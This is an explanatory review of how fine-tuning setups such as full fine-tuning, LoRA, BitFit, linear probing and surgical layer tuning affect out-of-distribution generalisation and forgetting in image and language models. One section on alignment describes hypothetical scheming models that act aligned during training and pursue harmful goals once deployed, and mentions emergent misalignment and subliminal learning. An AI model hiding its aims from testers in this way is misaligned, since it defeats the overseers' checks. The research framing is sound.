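# How the Choice of Which Weights to Fine-Tune Changes What a Model Generalises

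## What a fine-tuning setup decides

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that already has some general ability. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining. A developer then fine-tunes it on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as answers to medical questions or pieces of code. Both stages adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to lower the loss, which measures how far its outputs are from those in the data.

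The fine-tuning setup is everything the developer chooses apart from the data: which weights may change, what form the change may take, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates), the learning rate (the size of each update), any penalties, and the number of steps. Developers usually choose a setup for its memory use and speed. But two setups that fit the same examples equally well can still produce models that behave differently on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that differ in kind from the training data. For example, a request for marriage advice is out-of-distribution for a model fine-tuned only on programming exercises.

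A training set specifies only the outputs on its own examples. Many settings of the weights reproduce those outputs, so something other than the data must determine which one a training run reaches. This is called the inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. He argued that a learner needs such a basis because the training data alone give no grounds for any particular answer to a new question.

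Freezing a weight imposes a hard bias, which rules out any solution that needs that weight to change. A penalty on changing the weight is a soft bias, because it makes some solutions less favoured but leaves them all available. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) attributes much of the success of large networks to soft biases. Fine-tuning setups usually contain both kinds.

The behaviour at stake is mostly a matter of propensity, which is what a system tends to do, rather than capability, which is what it can do (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*). *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise definitions for experiments. A capability shows in how behaviour changes as a task gets harder, for example as the numbers in a sum get longer. A propensity shows in how behaviour changes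 with incentives, such as whether the prompt presents a harmful act as justified or whether anything hints that someone is watching. The rate of harmful answers on one fixed list of prompts therefore samples a propensity in only a few contexts and can miss what the model does in others. The distinction matters in practice, since *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in task performance.

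### The main setups

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Each fine-tuned version is therefore a complete new copy of the model, which takes a lot of storage when the model is large. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods train a small number of weights, either existing or newly added, and freeze the rest.

The best known of these is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A typical layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W0. LoRA freezes that matrix and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

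W = W0 + (α/r)BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Here r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets the scale of the update. A starts at random values and B at zero, so the product BA is zero at first and training begins from the pretrained model. A computes r features from the layer's input, and B maps each feature to a direction in the layer's output. However long training runs, the change to that output spans at most r directions.

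*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix dimension and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that size holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. The two thin matrices hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many.

Another option is to train some of the original weights and freeze the others. A developer might train only the last two layers, or only the biases, which are constants that a layer adds after multiplying its input by a weight matrix. (These biases are unrelated to inductive bias.) Training only the biases is called BitFit.

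The most restricted setup freezes all the original weights and trains a single steering vector, which is added to the model's activations, the intermediate values passed from one layer to the next. If the same vector is added at every position in the text, it is equivalent to one extra bias at one layer. This is more restricted than even rank-1 LoRA, which also adds a single direction but in an amount that depends on the input and can be zero. A steering vector adds the same amount every time, so its effect can differ between inputs only because of the frozen layers after it.

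| Setup | Possible change to one 4,096 × 4,096 layer | Trainable numbers | Relative to the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Any | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Eight directions, in amounts that depend on the input | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | One direction, in an amount that depends on the input | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| Bias or steering vector | One direction, in a constant amount | 4,096 | 0.02% |

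Training so few weights can still produce a good fit. Hu and colleagues report average scores on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, for RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights. Full fine-tuning scored 86.4, LoRA scored 87.2 with about 0.3 million trained weights, and bias-only training scored 85.2 with about 0.1 million. Inductive bias is worth studying here because the methods fit the tasks about equally well.

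### Why it matters which weights move

Call the set of trained weights S, and let f(x) be the model's output on an input x, taken as a single number for simplicity. A gradient step on x changes each weight in S in proportion to that weight's gradient, ∂f(x)/∂w, which is how strongly the output at x responds to a small change in the weight. The same change also moves the output at any other input x′, by an amount that depends on the gradients at x′. To first order, with a squared-error loss,

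change in f(x′) ≈ η × (error at x) × Σ over w in S of [∂f(x′)/∂w × ∂f(x)/∂w]

where η is the learning rate and the error is the target minus the current output. The sum measures how far the two inputs depend on the same trained weights in the same way. Researchers call it the neural tangent kernel; "gradient overlap" is a plainer name. Freezing a weight removes its term from the sum. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, write the same quantity layer by layer: the overlap for a chosen set of layers is the sum of the overlaps of those layers.

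*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives a version for classifiers and tests it on handwritten digits. One large training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for that image and for an image of a 9, which has a similar shape, but has almost no effect for an image of a 0. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the same kind of analysis to language models.

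A model with two weights is enough to show how the choice of S changes what a model generalises. Let f = w1x1 + w2x2, with w starting at (0, 0) and a single training example, x = (1, 1) with target 2. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 gives zero loss. If both weights train, their gradients are equal, so they rise together and stop at (1, 1). If only w1 trains, w2 stays at 0 and the run stops at (2, 0).

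| Input | Prediction after training both weights | Prediction after training only w1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training example | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The overlaps explain every entry. In this model, the gradient at an input is the input itself. With both weights in S, the training example overlaps with itself by 2 and with (1, 0) by 1, so the output at (1, 0) rises half as fast as the output at the training example and reaches 1. With only w1 in S, both overlaps are 1 and the two outputs rise together to 2. The overlap with (0, 1) is then zero, so the output there does not change.

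Changing the learning rates can also change the answer, without freezing either weight. If w1 has three times the learning rate of w2, the run stops at (1.5, 0.5), which fits the example just as well. The setup therefore includes both the list of trained weights and the optimiser with its settings.

LoRA also changes the overlaps. At the first step B is zero, so A receives no gradient and only B moves. The change to the layer is, up to a constant, the change that full fine-tuning would have made multiplied by AᵀA. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, describe the adapter as a gradient compressor because it compresses the full gradient through a thin matrix and then expands it again. How much a step on one input affects another therefore depends on how similar the two inputs are in the r random features that A computes.

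All of this holds for one small step. Over a whole run the gradients change, and the first-order approximation may fail. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested the approximation on 14 language tasks and found that it often describes fine-tuning when the task is framed as filling in a missing word. The paper also bounded the difference between LoRA's overlaps and those of full fine-tuning. Where the bound is tight and the approximation is good, the two methods should generalise similarly, so a large difference suggests that training has moved the model far from its starting point or that the comparison was unfair.

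Rahimi Afzal and colleagues penalised the distance between the new weights and the old to keep the model close to its starting point. On a test of grammatical judgement, a moderate penalty cut that distance from 0.96 to 0.35 and left accuracy at about 79.6%. The strongest penalty cut it to 0.28, and accuracy fell to 74.6%. So at least on this task, a model can stay near its starting point without losing accuracy. Their proofs cover squared error and plain gradient descent, though, while this experiment used LoRA on RoBERTa-base, which is very small by current standards.

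### What a fair comparison holds equal

If a fully fine-tuned model shows an unwanted trait more often than a LoRA model trained on the same data, the choice of which weights to train might explain the difference, or the LoRA model may have learned less of everything. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to compare the models at a similar training loss or a similar level of skill at the trained task. Training both for the same number of steps is not enough, because the methods learn at different speeds.

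The learning rate needs separate tuning for each method. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) trained LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model, at six learning rates. Average accuracy was 66.2% at the lowest rate, peaked at 77.6%, and fell to 61.1% at the highest. The 16.5-point gap between the best and worst rates is larger than most differences that papers report between methods. In over 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues also found LoRA and its variants more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting they varied.

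In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 earlier studies of LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then reran nine variants and ordinary LoRA, tuning the learning rate for each. The best rates differed by as much as tenfold between methods, but once each was tuned, their peak scores were within 1–2% of each other.

The same thing can happen between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe. With learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 2–3 percentage points higher than LoRA. The difference disappeared on the one architecture where they ran the same search for both methods.

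The design used by Alderete and colleagues is also a good example of how to handle chance. A training run depends on a random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples and the starting values of A. They used up to 15 seeds per condition, and they cite simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues in which comparisons with a single run per method missed three out of four real improvements. They also decided before the runs how small a difference would count as equivalence, since failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

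Experimenters nearly always tune the learning rate for performance on the trained task, but the two-weight example shows that it can affect generalisation too. Even a carefully matched comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore compares each method together with its tuned learning rate. Matched scores on the trained task also reveal little about behaviour elsewhere. The classifiers in Alderete and colleagues' study beat a larger model that was only prompted on familiar data, yet they flagged 27–66% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts as unsafe, against 2–3% for the larger model.

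### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, but no training set can cover every situation a deployed system will meet. The UK government's AI Security Institute treats this as a problem of inductive bias. Its *Learning Theory* agenda notes that infinitely many functions can match the training data and differ elsewhere, and concludes that inductive biases govern a model's behaviour in use more than the loss does. In the worst case it describes, a model behaves just like an aligned one during training and pursues harmful goals once deployed. The agenda's open questions include which choices of optimiser or architecture make training more likely to produce helpful or deceptive behaviour, and how much the result depends on the random starting point.

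Deception makes the question pressing because testing models and discarding those that misbehave works badly against it. A scheming model, which hides its aims until it can act on them, passes the tests. It would help a great deal if training tended to produce honest models by default, and if developers knew which choices strengthen that tendency. One way to study this is to train a model on a narrow signal, test it for a broad trait, and see how the trait changes as the training varies. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning both suit such experiments. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain leads to broad harmful behaviour. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that show no visible sign of it.

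One could reasonably object to calling all this inductive bias. In most machine-learning research, the term refers to something much lower-level, such as a tendency toward small weights or simple functions. Scheming is a pattern of behaviour, and nobody has shown how to derive it from facts about gradients and ranks. The overlap formula doesn't do this either, because it relates a training step on one input to the output on another and has no term for a trait such as honesty. For now, researchers have to establish the connection through experiments that change the setup and measure the trait directly. Any account of traits based on those experiments will have to be consistent with what theory establishes about the simpler cases.

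## Image classifiers: tuning the last layer, the first layers or the whole network

Two papers from 2022 showed that, in the simpler case of image classifiers, the choice of layers to train changes how well a model handles unfamiliar images. Researchers still build on both papers.

Most of an image classifier's layers turn an image into features, a list of numbers that might indicate fur or wheels. The last layer, or head, gives each class a score by taking a weighted sum of the features. A network pretrained on other images has no head for the new classes, so the developer adds one, usually with random weights. Linear probing trains only this head, while full fine-tuning trains it together with all the layers below.

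### Training only the head

Developers usually preferred full fine-tuning because it gave higher accuracy on images like those in the training set. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned standard image networks on six datasets and tested them on ten sets of images that differed from the training data. In DomainNet, for instance, the models trained on sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. In Living-17, the training images for "bear" included black bears and sloth bears, and the test images included brown bears and polar bears.

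| Accuracy (%) | Full fine-tuning | Head only | Head first, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average of 6 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-distribution, average of 10 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet: sketches to other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Living-17: new subtypes of animal | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| FMoW: satellite images from new continents | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1: a close copy of the training set | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

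Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better than linear probing on familiar images and 7 points worse on unfamiliar ones. Most of the 7 points came from three test sets: DomainNet, where the gap was 24 points, and ImageNet-R (artistic renderings) and ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong), where it was 18 points each. Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which both closely resemble their training sets, so the result applies to test images that differ greatly from the training images.

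Poor tuning probably does not explain why full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing on out-of-distribution images. Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates for full fine-tuning on most of the datasets, and it fitted the in-distribution images better than linear probing did. When they used the out-of-distribution test images to pick the learning rate and stopping point, which a developer could not normally do, full fine-tuning still reached only 61.3% accuracy on those images, against 67.1% for linear probing.

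The last column of the table shows their remedy, which is to train the head first and then the whole network. The most informative comparison is with ordinary full fine-tuning, because both methods can change every weight by the end. On ImageNet, both reached 81.7% accuracy on familiar images, but on the four shifted versions of ImageNet the two-step method averaged about 61% and ordinary full fine-tuning 48%. The head's starting point therefore affected how the model handled unfamiliar images, even with the same data, trainable weights and accuracy on familiar images.

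### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network, f(x) = v·(Gx), where the matrix G computes the features and v is the head. A gradient step on a training input x changes the features of another input x′ as follows:

change in Gx′ ∝ (error at x) × v × (x·x′)

If x′ is perpendicular to every training input, x·x′ is always zero and the features of x′ never change. The head v starts at random values, so the first errors are large, and correcting them changes the feature weights G as well as v. This shifts the features of inputs similar to the training data, and the head adjusts to the shifted features. The adjusted head then no longer matches the features of x′, which have stayed the same.

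A network with two inputs and one feature is enough to show the effect. Suppose the network computes f = v(g1x1 + g2x2), the correct answer is x1 + x2, and pretraining has produced perfect features, g1 = g2 = 1. The only training example is (1, 0), with target 1.

| What trains | Head starts at | Final v | Final g1 | Final g2 | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1), where 1 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
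| Head only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything | 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Everything | 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Head first, then everything | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, g1 grows and helps fit the example, so the head stops at 0.79 when it needed to reach 1. (Very small gradient steps leave g1² − v² unchanged and the fit requires v × g1 = 1, which together determine the final values.) A head that starts at 2 is too large, so g1 shrinks to 0.55 and the head stops at 1.82, even further from 1. In the last row, the head reaches 1 before the features can move, so no error remains to change them.

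Kumar and colleagues' main theorem sets a minimum for the out-of-distribution error of full fine-tuning in networks of this kind:

√(error) ≥ √σ × [(cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε]

Here φ is the distance between the starting head and the ideal head, and ε is the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones. The angle θ compares the pretrained features with the directions missing from the training data, k is the number of features, and w* is the correct predictor. The factor σ is small if the unfamiliar inputs barely vary in some direction. The lower bound rises with φ, which is why a better starting head helps. It holds throughout training, so stopping early does not remove it. When ε is large, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

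Changing the pretrained features does less harm when they are poor to begin with. When Kumar and colleagues switched to a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the unfamiliar Living-17 images, with 71% accuracy against 66%.

They also measured how far the features moved on Living-17. Full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, while the two-step method moved both about 20 times less. Under full fine-tuning, the features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but only by about 13%. In the linear theory, features do not move at all for inputs perpendicular to the training data. Real photographs of different bears are far from perpendicular, so the theory probably predicts the direction of the effect in these networks but not its full size.

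Later experiments reproduced the problem with CLIP, a model that can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing them with written class names. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), plain full fine-tuning raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 81.3% but lowered its average accuracy on three shifted test sets from 62.6% to 60.4%. WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, scored 82.5% on ImageNet and 66.6% on the shifted sets.

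The two-step remedy has worked well in later studies, although newer methods beat it. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studied many clients each adapting a shared model to their own data, and found that the two-step method did better than other strategies. In *TRACER* (2026), it averaged 59.9% on five shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 58.4% for CLIP with no fine-tuning and 64.1% for the paper's own method, which uses a penalty during training. But on ImageNet-R the two-step model scored 72.8%, below the original CLIP's 77.7%, so starting with a good head does not preserve all of the model's original abilities.

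### Matching the layers to the shift

Linear probing follows the common practice of freezing the early layers and training the late ones. Some of the same researchers later found cases where the reverse works better. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee, Chen and colleagues trained one block of layers at a time and froze the others.

They tested something different from Kumar and colleagues. They first trained a network on a large source dataset, then fine-tuned it on a small labelled sample from a shifted dataset, and tested it on more images from that shifted dataset. In one task, they trained on 50,000 ordinary images and fine-tuned on 1,000 corrupted ones. Because the test images come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning images, the results show how well a model adapts to a shift it has seen examples of, which is easier than handling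 one it has not.

The seven main tasks cover three kinds of shift. An input-level shift changes the pixels, for example through blur or noise. A feature-level shift keeps the same classes but changes the subtypes they contain. An output-level shift changes how the images relate to the labels, while the images look the same.

| Shift | Task | Best part to train | Full fine-tuning (%) | Best single block (%) |
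|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | CIFAR-C, corrupted images | First block | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| Input | ImageNet-C, corrupted images | First block | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Feature | Living-17, new animal subtypes | Middle block | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Feature | Entity-30, new object subtypes | Middle block | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Output | CIFAR-Flip, label n becomes 9 − n | Last layer | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Output | Waterbirds, background no longer predicts the bird | Last layer | 88.0 | 89.9 |
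| Output | CelebA, gender no longer predicts hair colour | Last layer | 82.2 | 86.2 |

Some of these gains are small, and the one on Living-17 is within the margin of error. The pattern in the third column is more convincing, and it also appeared in two natural shifts. On tissue scans from new hospitals, where lighting differs, training only the embedding layer at the input scored 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for full fine-tuning. On satellite images from new regions, where buildings have different shapes and spacing, training the last three attention blocks scored 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning.

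Lee and colleagues then created shifts at known locations by adding random noise to the weights of one block of a trained network. They tried to repair the damage by training each block in turn. With noise in the first block, training that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for training the whole network and 33.7% for training only the last layer.

The advantage of training one block was largest when there were no labels. In one experiment, a model adapted to a stream of corrupted ImageNet images by making its predictions more confident. Accuracy was 46.5% without adaptation, 49.0% when only the first block was trained, and 1.8% when the whole network was trained.

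Theory explains the pattern for two-layer networks. If a shift multiplies every input by an invertible matrix, tuning the first layer can undo it by multiplying that layer's weights by the inverse, whereas a frozen first layer may discard information that no head can recover. If a shift multiplies every label by a constant, tuning the head can correct for it by multiplying the head's weights by the same constant, but tuning the first layer may not be enough. For example, if the features can't be negative and the head's weights are all positive, no change to the first layer can produce the negative outputs needed when positive labels change sign.

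The paper also proves that with little data, training only the first layer can beat training both layers. For some shifts, first-layer training reaches zero loss on the new distribution and full fine-tuning never does. For example, suppose pretraining leaves the small network from before with v = 1, g1 = 1 and g2 = 0, because x2 was always zero. The shift introduces x2, and the correct answer is now x1 + x2. The training example is (0, 1), with target 1. If the head, v, is frozen, g2 rises to 1 and the model is right everywhere. If both layers train, g2 stops at 0.79 and v rises to 1.27, so the prediction at (1, 0) rises from the correct value of 1 to 1.27.

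Kumar and colleagues described the same mechanism, but in their case freezing the features prevented the damage, while here freezing the head does. In both cases, two layers are trained together while the data determine only their product.

### Why "train fewer weights" is the wrong lesson

The results in both papers are evidence against always training as few weights as possible. The best choice depends on whether the frozen layers already suit the new task. On the satellite images, training only the last layer scored 36.9%, 2 points below full fine-tuning. On the tissue scans, training the last three blocks scored almost 5 points below full fine-tuning. In the noise experiment, training only the first block when the damage was in the second scored 27.7%, compared with 91.9% for training the whole network.

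The amount of data also matters. Lee and colleagues found that the advantage of training one block on corrupted images shrank as they added more examples, and they expect training more layers to help when data are plentiful. Kumar and colleagues' best method ends by training every weight.

More recent papers report similar results. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found parameter-efficient methods competitive on DomainNet but less effective on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs that differ more from the pretraining images. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the frozen features at each layer of a vision model. The last layer's features worked well on ordinary photographs, but features from intermediate layers became more useful as the shift from the pretraining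 data grew. The best layer to attach a head to therefore depends on the images, even when a developer trains only the head.

Choosing the layers automatically is difficult. Lee and colleagues tried freezing the layers with the noisiest gradients, which scored 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip, against 85.9% for full fine-tuning. They got better results by training every layer but giving a higher learning rate to those with large gradients relative to their weights. This matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven tasks, though on CIFAR-Flip it was 6 points below tuning the best single block. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) extends the approach to models that control robots, giving each region of the network its own LoRA rank. Other researchers have compared layers in language models.

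### Sparse updates and the gap between training and test error

Sparse methods choose individual channels or columns throughout the network instead of whole blocks. *Dars* (Park and Park, 2025) starts from the idea that pretraining aligns the layers of a network with its data and that fine-tuning on very different data disrupts this alignment. The method trains two sets of channels, one chosen at random and one whose gradients lie mostly within the main directions the pretrained network already uses. Raising the share of random channels lets the model fit the new task more freely but moves it further from its pretrained structure.

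*DARS* reports state-of-the-art results on commonsense and arithmetic benchmarks with two 7-billion-weight language models. It uses "out-of-distribution" for fine-tuning data that differ from the pretraining data, whereas Kumar and colleagues use it for test data that differ from the fine-tuning data. Good scores on the new tasks are therefore not evidence that the method would do well on test data that differ from the fine-tuning data.

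*Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 fine-tuning methods on 10 pretrained models and 14 datasets. Its simplest new method fixes LoRA's matrix A so that it picks out r of a layer's inputs, and trains only B. The update then changes just r columns of each weight matrix. The method was usually competitive, but on a logic test with the language model TinyLlama it scored 39.1%, against 47.5% for full fine-tuning.

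The paper helps separate two things that people often call generalisation. These are test accuracy and the generalisation gap, which is the loss on test data minus the loss on training data. A model that learns little can have a small gap because it does about equally badly on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 with the vision model ViT-Base, full fine-tuning had the smallest gap of all the methods but also the lowest test accuracy, 98.06% against 98.71% for LoRA. On another image dataset, with a smaller model, full fine-tuning had a gap about 25 times larger than the new sparse method's, yet its test accuracy was higher, at 79.7% against 78.0%.

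Cadenhead and colleagues also derive upper limits on the gap. For ordinary LoRA, one term in the limit grows with the square root of the combined input and output sizes of the layers. Fixing A leaves only the output sizes, which makes the term about 30% smaller for square matrices. However, these limits don't bound the test loss, and the measured gaps did not always follow the predicted order. In both the theory and the experiments, test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so the results don't cover out-of-distribution performance.

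### Reusing or relearning features

Kumar and colleagues showed that the starting point of the head matters. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, show that the size of the weights before pretraining matters too. They study diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own path through two weights, one in each layer, and the product of those weights is the input's coefficient. A second set of paths with a minus sign allows negative coefficients. After pretraining, they reset the second-layer weights to γ and fine-tune the network until it fits its new data perfectly.

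Many sets of coefficients fit the data. Anguita and colleagues prove that training picks the set with the lowest total cost, where the cost of each coefficient β depends on a number s:

cost ≈ β²/(2s) when β is much smaller than s, and roughly proportional to |β| when β is much larger

When the weights start very small before pretraining, s has a simple form:

s ≈ 2(1 + λ)|β_pre| + γ²

Here β_pre is the input's coefficient after pretraining, and λ, which runs from −1 to 1, compares the initial sizes of the two layers. If λ is near 1, the first layer starts larger. Inputs that mattered in pretraining then have a large s and are easy to use again, so the network reuses its old features with little change. If λ is near −1 and γ is small, s is close to zero for every input, and fine-tuning favours solutions that use few inputs, regardless of what the network learned in pretraining. A large γ,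 or large initial weights overall, makes s large for every input, and fine-tuning then favours neither old features nor few features. Values of λ in between allow the network to reuse some old features and drop others, but the theory proves that no setting gives the full benefit of both reusing old features and using few.

Reuse is best when the new task needs all the old features, but a lower λ does better when it needs only a small subset of them. To test this beyond the simple model, Anguita and colleagues pretrained an image network on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the remaining two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Shrinking the early layers' initial weights improved accuracy on the new classes, although the order of the individual settings was not always consistent.

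The inductive bias of full fine-tuning depends partly on the base model's initialisation before pretraining, so a comparison of fine-tuning setups on one base model may not hold for another. A developer who downloads a base model can't change that initialisation, but can still choose the head's starting values.

In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) calculate how much data this kind of reuse can save. If pretraining has identified relevant inputs and the signs of their coefficients, ordinary fine-tuning needs about as many examples as a statistical method that is given a list of the inputs pretraining used and penalises them less.

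Neither of these theory papers tests a model on data that differs from its fine-tuning data. Anguita and colleagues' theory measures how far the learned coefficients are from the true ones, for test inputs drawn in the same way as the training inputs. Correct coefficients give correct answers on every input in a linear model, but not necessarily in a deep network. Their image experiments tested the network only on new pictures of the two classes it had just learned.

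## Code, mathematics and instructions: what LoRA and full fine-tuning learn and forget

Image classifiers with similar accuracy on familiar images can differ widely on unfamiliar ones. In language models, researchers have mostly looked for such differences in forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. For example, a model trained with LoRA and one trained with full fine-tuning might score the same in programming but lose different amounts of common-sense reasoning ability.

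### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, the starting point for most later work. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either continued pretraining or instruction fine-tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw text, such as Python files. Instruction fine-tuning used questions with answers, 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, repeated up to 16 times. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and tried LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

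Learning is measured by the percentage of programming or school mathematics problems that the model solves, and forgetting by its average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

| Training | Task score, full (%) | Task score, LoRA rank 256 (%) | Old abilities, full (%) | Old abilities, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
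| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The task scores are the best that each method reached, while the scores on old abilities may come from other points in training. The first row is the only one where both of a method's scores are certain to come from the same model. In that row, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, which is unsurprising because a model that changes less is likely to forget less.

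Comparing the two methods at equal skill is more informative. In instruction fine-tuning on code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's programming score and forgot less. On mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting during instruction fine-tuning, and during continued pretraining it eventually learned much more than LoRA without forgetting more. LoRA therefore had an advantage at equal skill only on code, which also caused more forgetting than mathematics did.

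*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical exam questions. Full fine-tuning scored 39.8% and LoRA 39.0%, a difference within the margin of error. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose on Wikipedia text by 44% after full fine-tuning and 17% after LoRA. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell by 9.3 and 6 points respectively.

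Biderman and colleagues also sampled 50 solutions to each programming problem. Full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct solutions than the original model, and LoRA fell in between. LoRA reduced forgetting more than two standard ways of restraining training: weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With either method, the model forgot about as much as with plain full fine-tuning.

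To see why LoRA learned less, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and counted how many directions accounted for 90% of the variance in the difference. The number was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it grew with more data. This may explain part of the learning gap, but the paper measured it only for continued pretraining on code. Many of those directions may also be unnecessary for the task, since adding a little random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spread of directions.

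### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reached a more favourable conclusion about LoRA. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, tuned the learning rate for every condition, and measured loss instead of scoring answers. On instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA learned nearly as fast as full fine-tuning and reached nearly the same final loss. Lower-rank LoRA kept up at first but later fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. The researchers attribute this to small adapters running out of capacity.

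They estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per weight and that a dataset contains at most about 1 bit per token. These figures explain some of Biderman and colleagues' results. A rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million weights and can store about 1.3 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens may contain up to 20 billion bits. LoRA should therefore fall behind full fine-tuning in continued pretraining, as it did.

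Limited capacity does not seem to explain why LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on code instructions. A rank-64 adapter can store about 320 million bits, over four times what the 73 million training tokens could contain. Yet it solved 41.7% of the programming problems after four passes through the data, against 49.7% for full fine-tuning at its best. Some of this gap may arise because the capacity figures are based on loss, while the scores count working programs, and a small difference in loss could have a larger effect on whether a whole program runs correctly.

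Later work found that LoRA nearly matched full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA on validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Across 14 models, Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and Biderman and colleagues also recommend a tenfold difference. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a median ratio of about 33. The exact ratio is hard to determine because the loss changes little near the best rate.

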